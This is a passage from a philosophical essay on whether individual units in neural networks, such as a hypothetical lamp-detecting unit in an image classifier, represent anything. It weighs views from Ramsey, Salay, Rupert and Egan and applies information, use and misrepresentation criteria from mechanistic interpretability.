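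Shea also requires that a system with representations produce its outcome robustly, meaning in response to various inputs and in various circumstances. Artiga reports that Shea doubts whether many simple detectors meet this condition, but Artiga argues that their content can explain success without it. An image classifier may well meet the condition as a whole, since it can recognize a living room from many angles and with different furniture. Even if it does, that doesn't show that every unit inside it contributes to its robustness in a way that requires content.

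### Whether detectors are only relays

William Ramsey objects that detectors merely pass causes along. Salay quotes his argument about bacteria whose magnets guide them toward oxygen-poor water. The magnets affect which way a bacterium swims, but its propellers don't use them as information about the water. An observer could tell from a dissolving salt crystal that water is present, but the crystal doesn't represent water, and its dissolving doesn't depend on what the observer could learn.

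A lamp can cause a unit to fire, and the firing can raise the score for "living room", without any part of the network representing lamps. The next layer just multiplies the unit's activation by a weight. This is a good objection to inferring content from an overlap score and an ablation result, because they show only cause and effect.

Rupert answers that we should distinguish the cause of a particular firing from the cause of the connection. When the unit's response raises the score for "living room", the size of the response causes the increase, and what the unit represents has no further effect. But in the calculation above, the connection exists and has a positive weight because the unit's firings went together with lamps in living rooms. Dretske calls this a structuring cause. Rupert adds that a detector becomes a mental representation only in a system whose parts together explain intelligent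 behavior, and only if processes such as backpropagation gave the detector its role. Someone could accept his reply to Ramsey and still doubt that an ordinary image classifier is such a system.

Ramsey could reply that the training process responds only to numbers, so the word "information" adds nothing to the causal history. This part of the disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since both sides can accept that the correlation with lamps explains the weight but disagree about whether that counts as the network using information about lamps.

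Ramsey accepts other kinds of representation, such as a map whose layout matches the place it represents. A family of curve detectors may have some of this structure, because neighboring units respond to neighboring orientations. A single lamp unit has much less structure to match. Artiga cites an argument that even "active" and "inactive" can form a very simple map of "present" and "absent", but counting that as a map makes the requirement so easy to meet that it hardly distinguishes a map from a relay.

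Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that neurons can't be detectors at all. In her view, an ant is a worker only because of its role in a colony, and a magnetized rod is a metal detector only when someone uses it to find metal. Likewise, an engine helps a car accelerate without itself accelerating. To call a neuron a detector, we would have to say that a larger system uses the neuron's information. According to Salay, using information already requires the ability to represent, so if we then explain how the larger system represents things by pointing to its detectors, our explanation is circular.

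Salay's point about roles is convincing, and it is another reason a unit's responses can't establish its content by themselves. Her charge of circularity holds if a system must understand information to use it. Shea's robot suggests a weaker sense of use, in which a system uses a correlation if the correlation explains how it reaches its goal. In an image classifier, people also set the standard of success, by deciding which photographs to label "living room". The lamp unit's content might therefore derive from human purposes, as the percent sign's meaning does. That wouldn't answer Salay's question of how minds represent in the first place, but people who label a classifier's units usually aren't trying to answer it.

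### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that talk about content is useful, but denies that it belongs to the scientific explanation. Heemskerk reconstructs this view from several papers. Egan's "theory proper" contains the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and facts about what its states covary with. The content is a gloss, chosen to help readers see why the theory matters. A scientist who says that a cell represents faces could also have said "two dots above a curved line", which covaries with the cell's activity too. The scientist says "face" because she wants to explain how we recognize faces.

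For the lamp unit, the theory proper would contain its weights, the calculation it performs, and the fact that it fires at 90 lamps and 10 white hats. "Lamp detector" would be a convenient summary for people who want to know how the network recognizes living rooms. Whether the firings at white hats are mistakes would depend on why we are asking. This account fits how researchers often choose labels, and it explains why "lamp" seems natural although "lamp or white hat" matches the firings better.

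Egan sets two conditions for content to be more than a gloss. First, scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change the system. Second, some natural relation, rather than the scientists' aims in communicating, must determine the content. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

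Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that each face cell multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. A two-number version shows Heemskerk's point. Suppose a face has a shape value of 0.8 and an appearance value of 0.3. A cell with weights $(1, 0)$ responds 0.8, and a cell with weights $(0, 1)$ responds 0.3. Both cells perform the same operation, a dot product. To understand what each cell contributes to recognizing a face, we have to know that the first number measures shape and the second measures appearance.

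One could object that these are different mathematical functions because their weights differ. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains the values of the weights, which make sense only in terms of the facial features the cells respond to. This doesn't fully answer Egan, who already includes the covariation between cell responses and facial features in the theory proper. Heemskerk's stronger argument is that covariation is too broad to determine content, since faces also covary with hands. Content must be something that earlier stages of the system can pick up and later stages can decode. This restricts the possible contents without appealing to what scientists find convenient.

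Suppose a unit responds 5 to lamps and 9 to white hats, but the next layer treats every value above 5 as 5. A researcher who records the unit can tell lamps from white hats, but the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. By Heemskerk's standard, the difference between 5 and 9 can't be part of the content. It is hard to find out what later stages of a brain decode, and Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao's proposal about this needs more testing. In an artificial network, researchers can use the next layer's weights to calculate the effect of each response.

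Even if Heemskerk is right, this gives little support to ordinary detector labels. The study defined "shape" precisely, using marked points on 200 faces, but it never defined "face", so Heemskerk accepts that calling these cells representations of faces is a gloss. The label "lamp" is also a gloss until somebody defines it by features they can vary one at a time, as researchers did for curves. The precise content might then be a range of outlines and brightness patterns that no single English word describes.

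### Three criteria applied to the lamp unit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property $Z$. They paraphrase them from work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information:** the activations carry enough information about $Z$ that a classifier could learn to read $Z$ from them.
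- **Use:** the model uses this information, so removing it makes the model worse at the relevant task.
- **Misrepresentation:** inserting activations from an input that has $Z$ into the processing of one that doesn't makes the model more likely to treat the second input as having $Z$.

They measure information by mutual information, which is how much knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about $Z$:

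$$I(h;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a photograph has $Z$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the unit fired. For "lamp" in our 1,000 photographs, the uncertainty falls from 0.44 bits to 0.05, so the unit carries 0.39 bits about lamps. It carries 0.03 bits for "white hat" and 0.47 for "lamp or white hat". "Lamp" probably passes, since a classifier that labeled a photograph "lamp" whenever the unit fired would be correct for 99% of the photographs. But "lamp or white hat" scores higher, as it did on overlap.

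We also can't tell from the information a unit carries which of its responses would be mistakes. A unit that fired at everything except lamps and white hats would carry exactly as much information about lamps as one that fired only at lamps and white hats. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person wearing glasses that flip the image. Her visual system has as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but she reaches to the wrong side. To explain that as a misrepresentation, we have to consider how she uses the information.

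The second criterion, use, rules out units that fire at lamps but have no effect on the output. The lamp unit meets it if silencing the unit makes the network worse at recognizing living rooms. However, silencing the unit removes what it contributes for lamps and for white hats together. To separate them, we need to look at the two kinds of photograph:

| Photographs | Effect of silencing if the unit's firings at hats mislead the network | Effect of silencing if they help the network |
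|---|---|---|
| Lamps | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| White hats | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

If lamps are much more common than white hats, overall accuracy falls in both cases, so accuracy on white hats is more informative. If it rises, the unit's link to lamps helps with the task and its link to hats doesn't, which favors the label "lamp".

Removing only the information about lamps would be a more direct test, but it is hard to be sure that nothing else is removed too. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's criticism of a method that repeatedly finds and removes directions a classifier could use to detect a property. She argues that the method can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from rival content that accompanies it. For example, if lamps and white hats activate the same direction, removing that direction removes information about both.

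To test for misrepresentation, we could take a photograph of an empty hallway and replace the unit's response with its response to a lamp. If the score for "living room" rises, the network is treating the hallway a little more as though it contained a lamp. This shows that the unit can push the network toward an error, and the idle unit would fail the test. But the test can't show whether the unit's content is "lamp" or "lamp or white hat", because the hallway contains neither object and the inserted response is mistaken either way. The result would also be the same if the content were "pale shade" or "thing beside a sofa".

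The criteria are therefore good for testing whether a unit plays a representational role for a property we have already chosen, but several properties can pass at once. They don't tell us whether the ten ordinary firings at white hats were mistakes. We would have a better case for calling a firing a mistake if the network labeled a ski slope a living room when the unit fired at a white hat, but labeled it correctly when we silenced the unit. By the standard of the training labels, the firing would then have contributed to a wrong answer about the scene. To call it a mistake about lamps as well, we would still need a reason to think that the unit's function is to respond to lamps, and its training history is the most likely place to find one.
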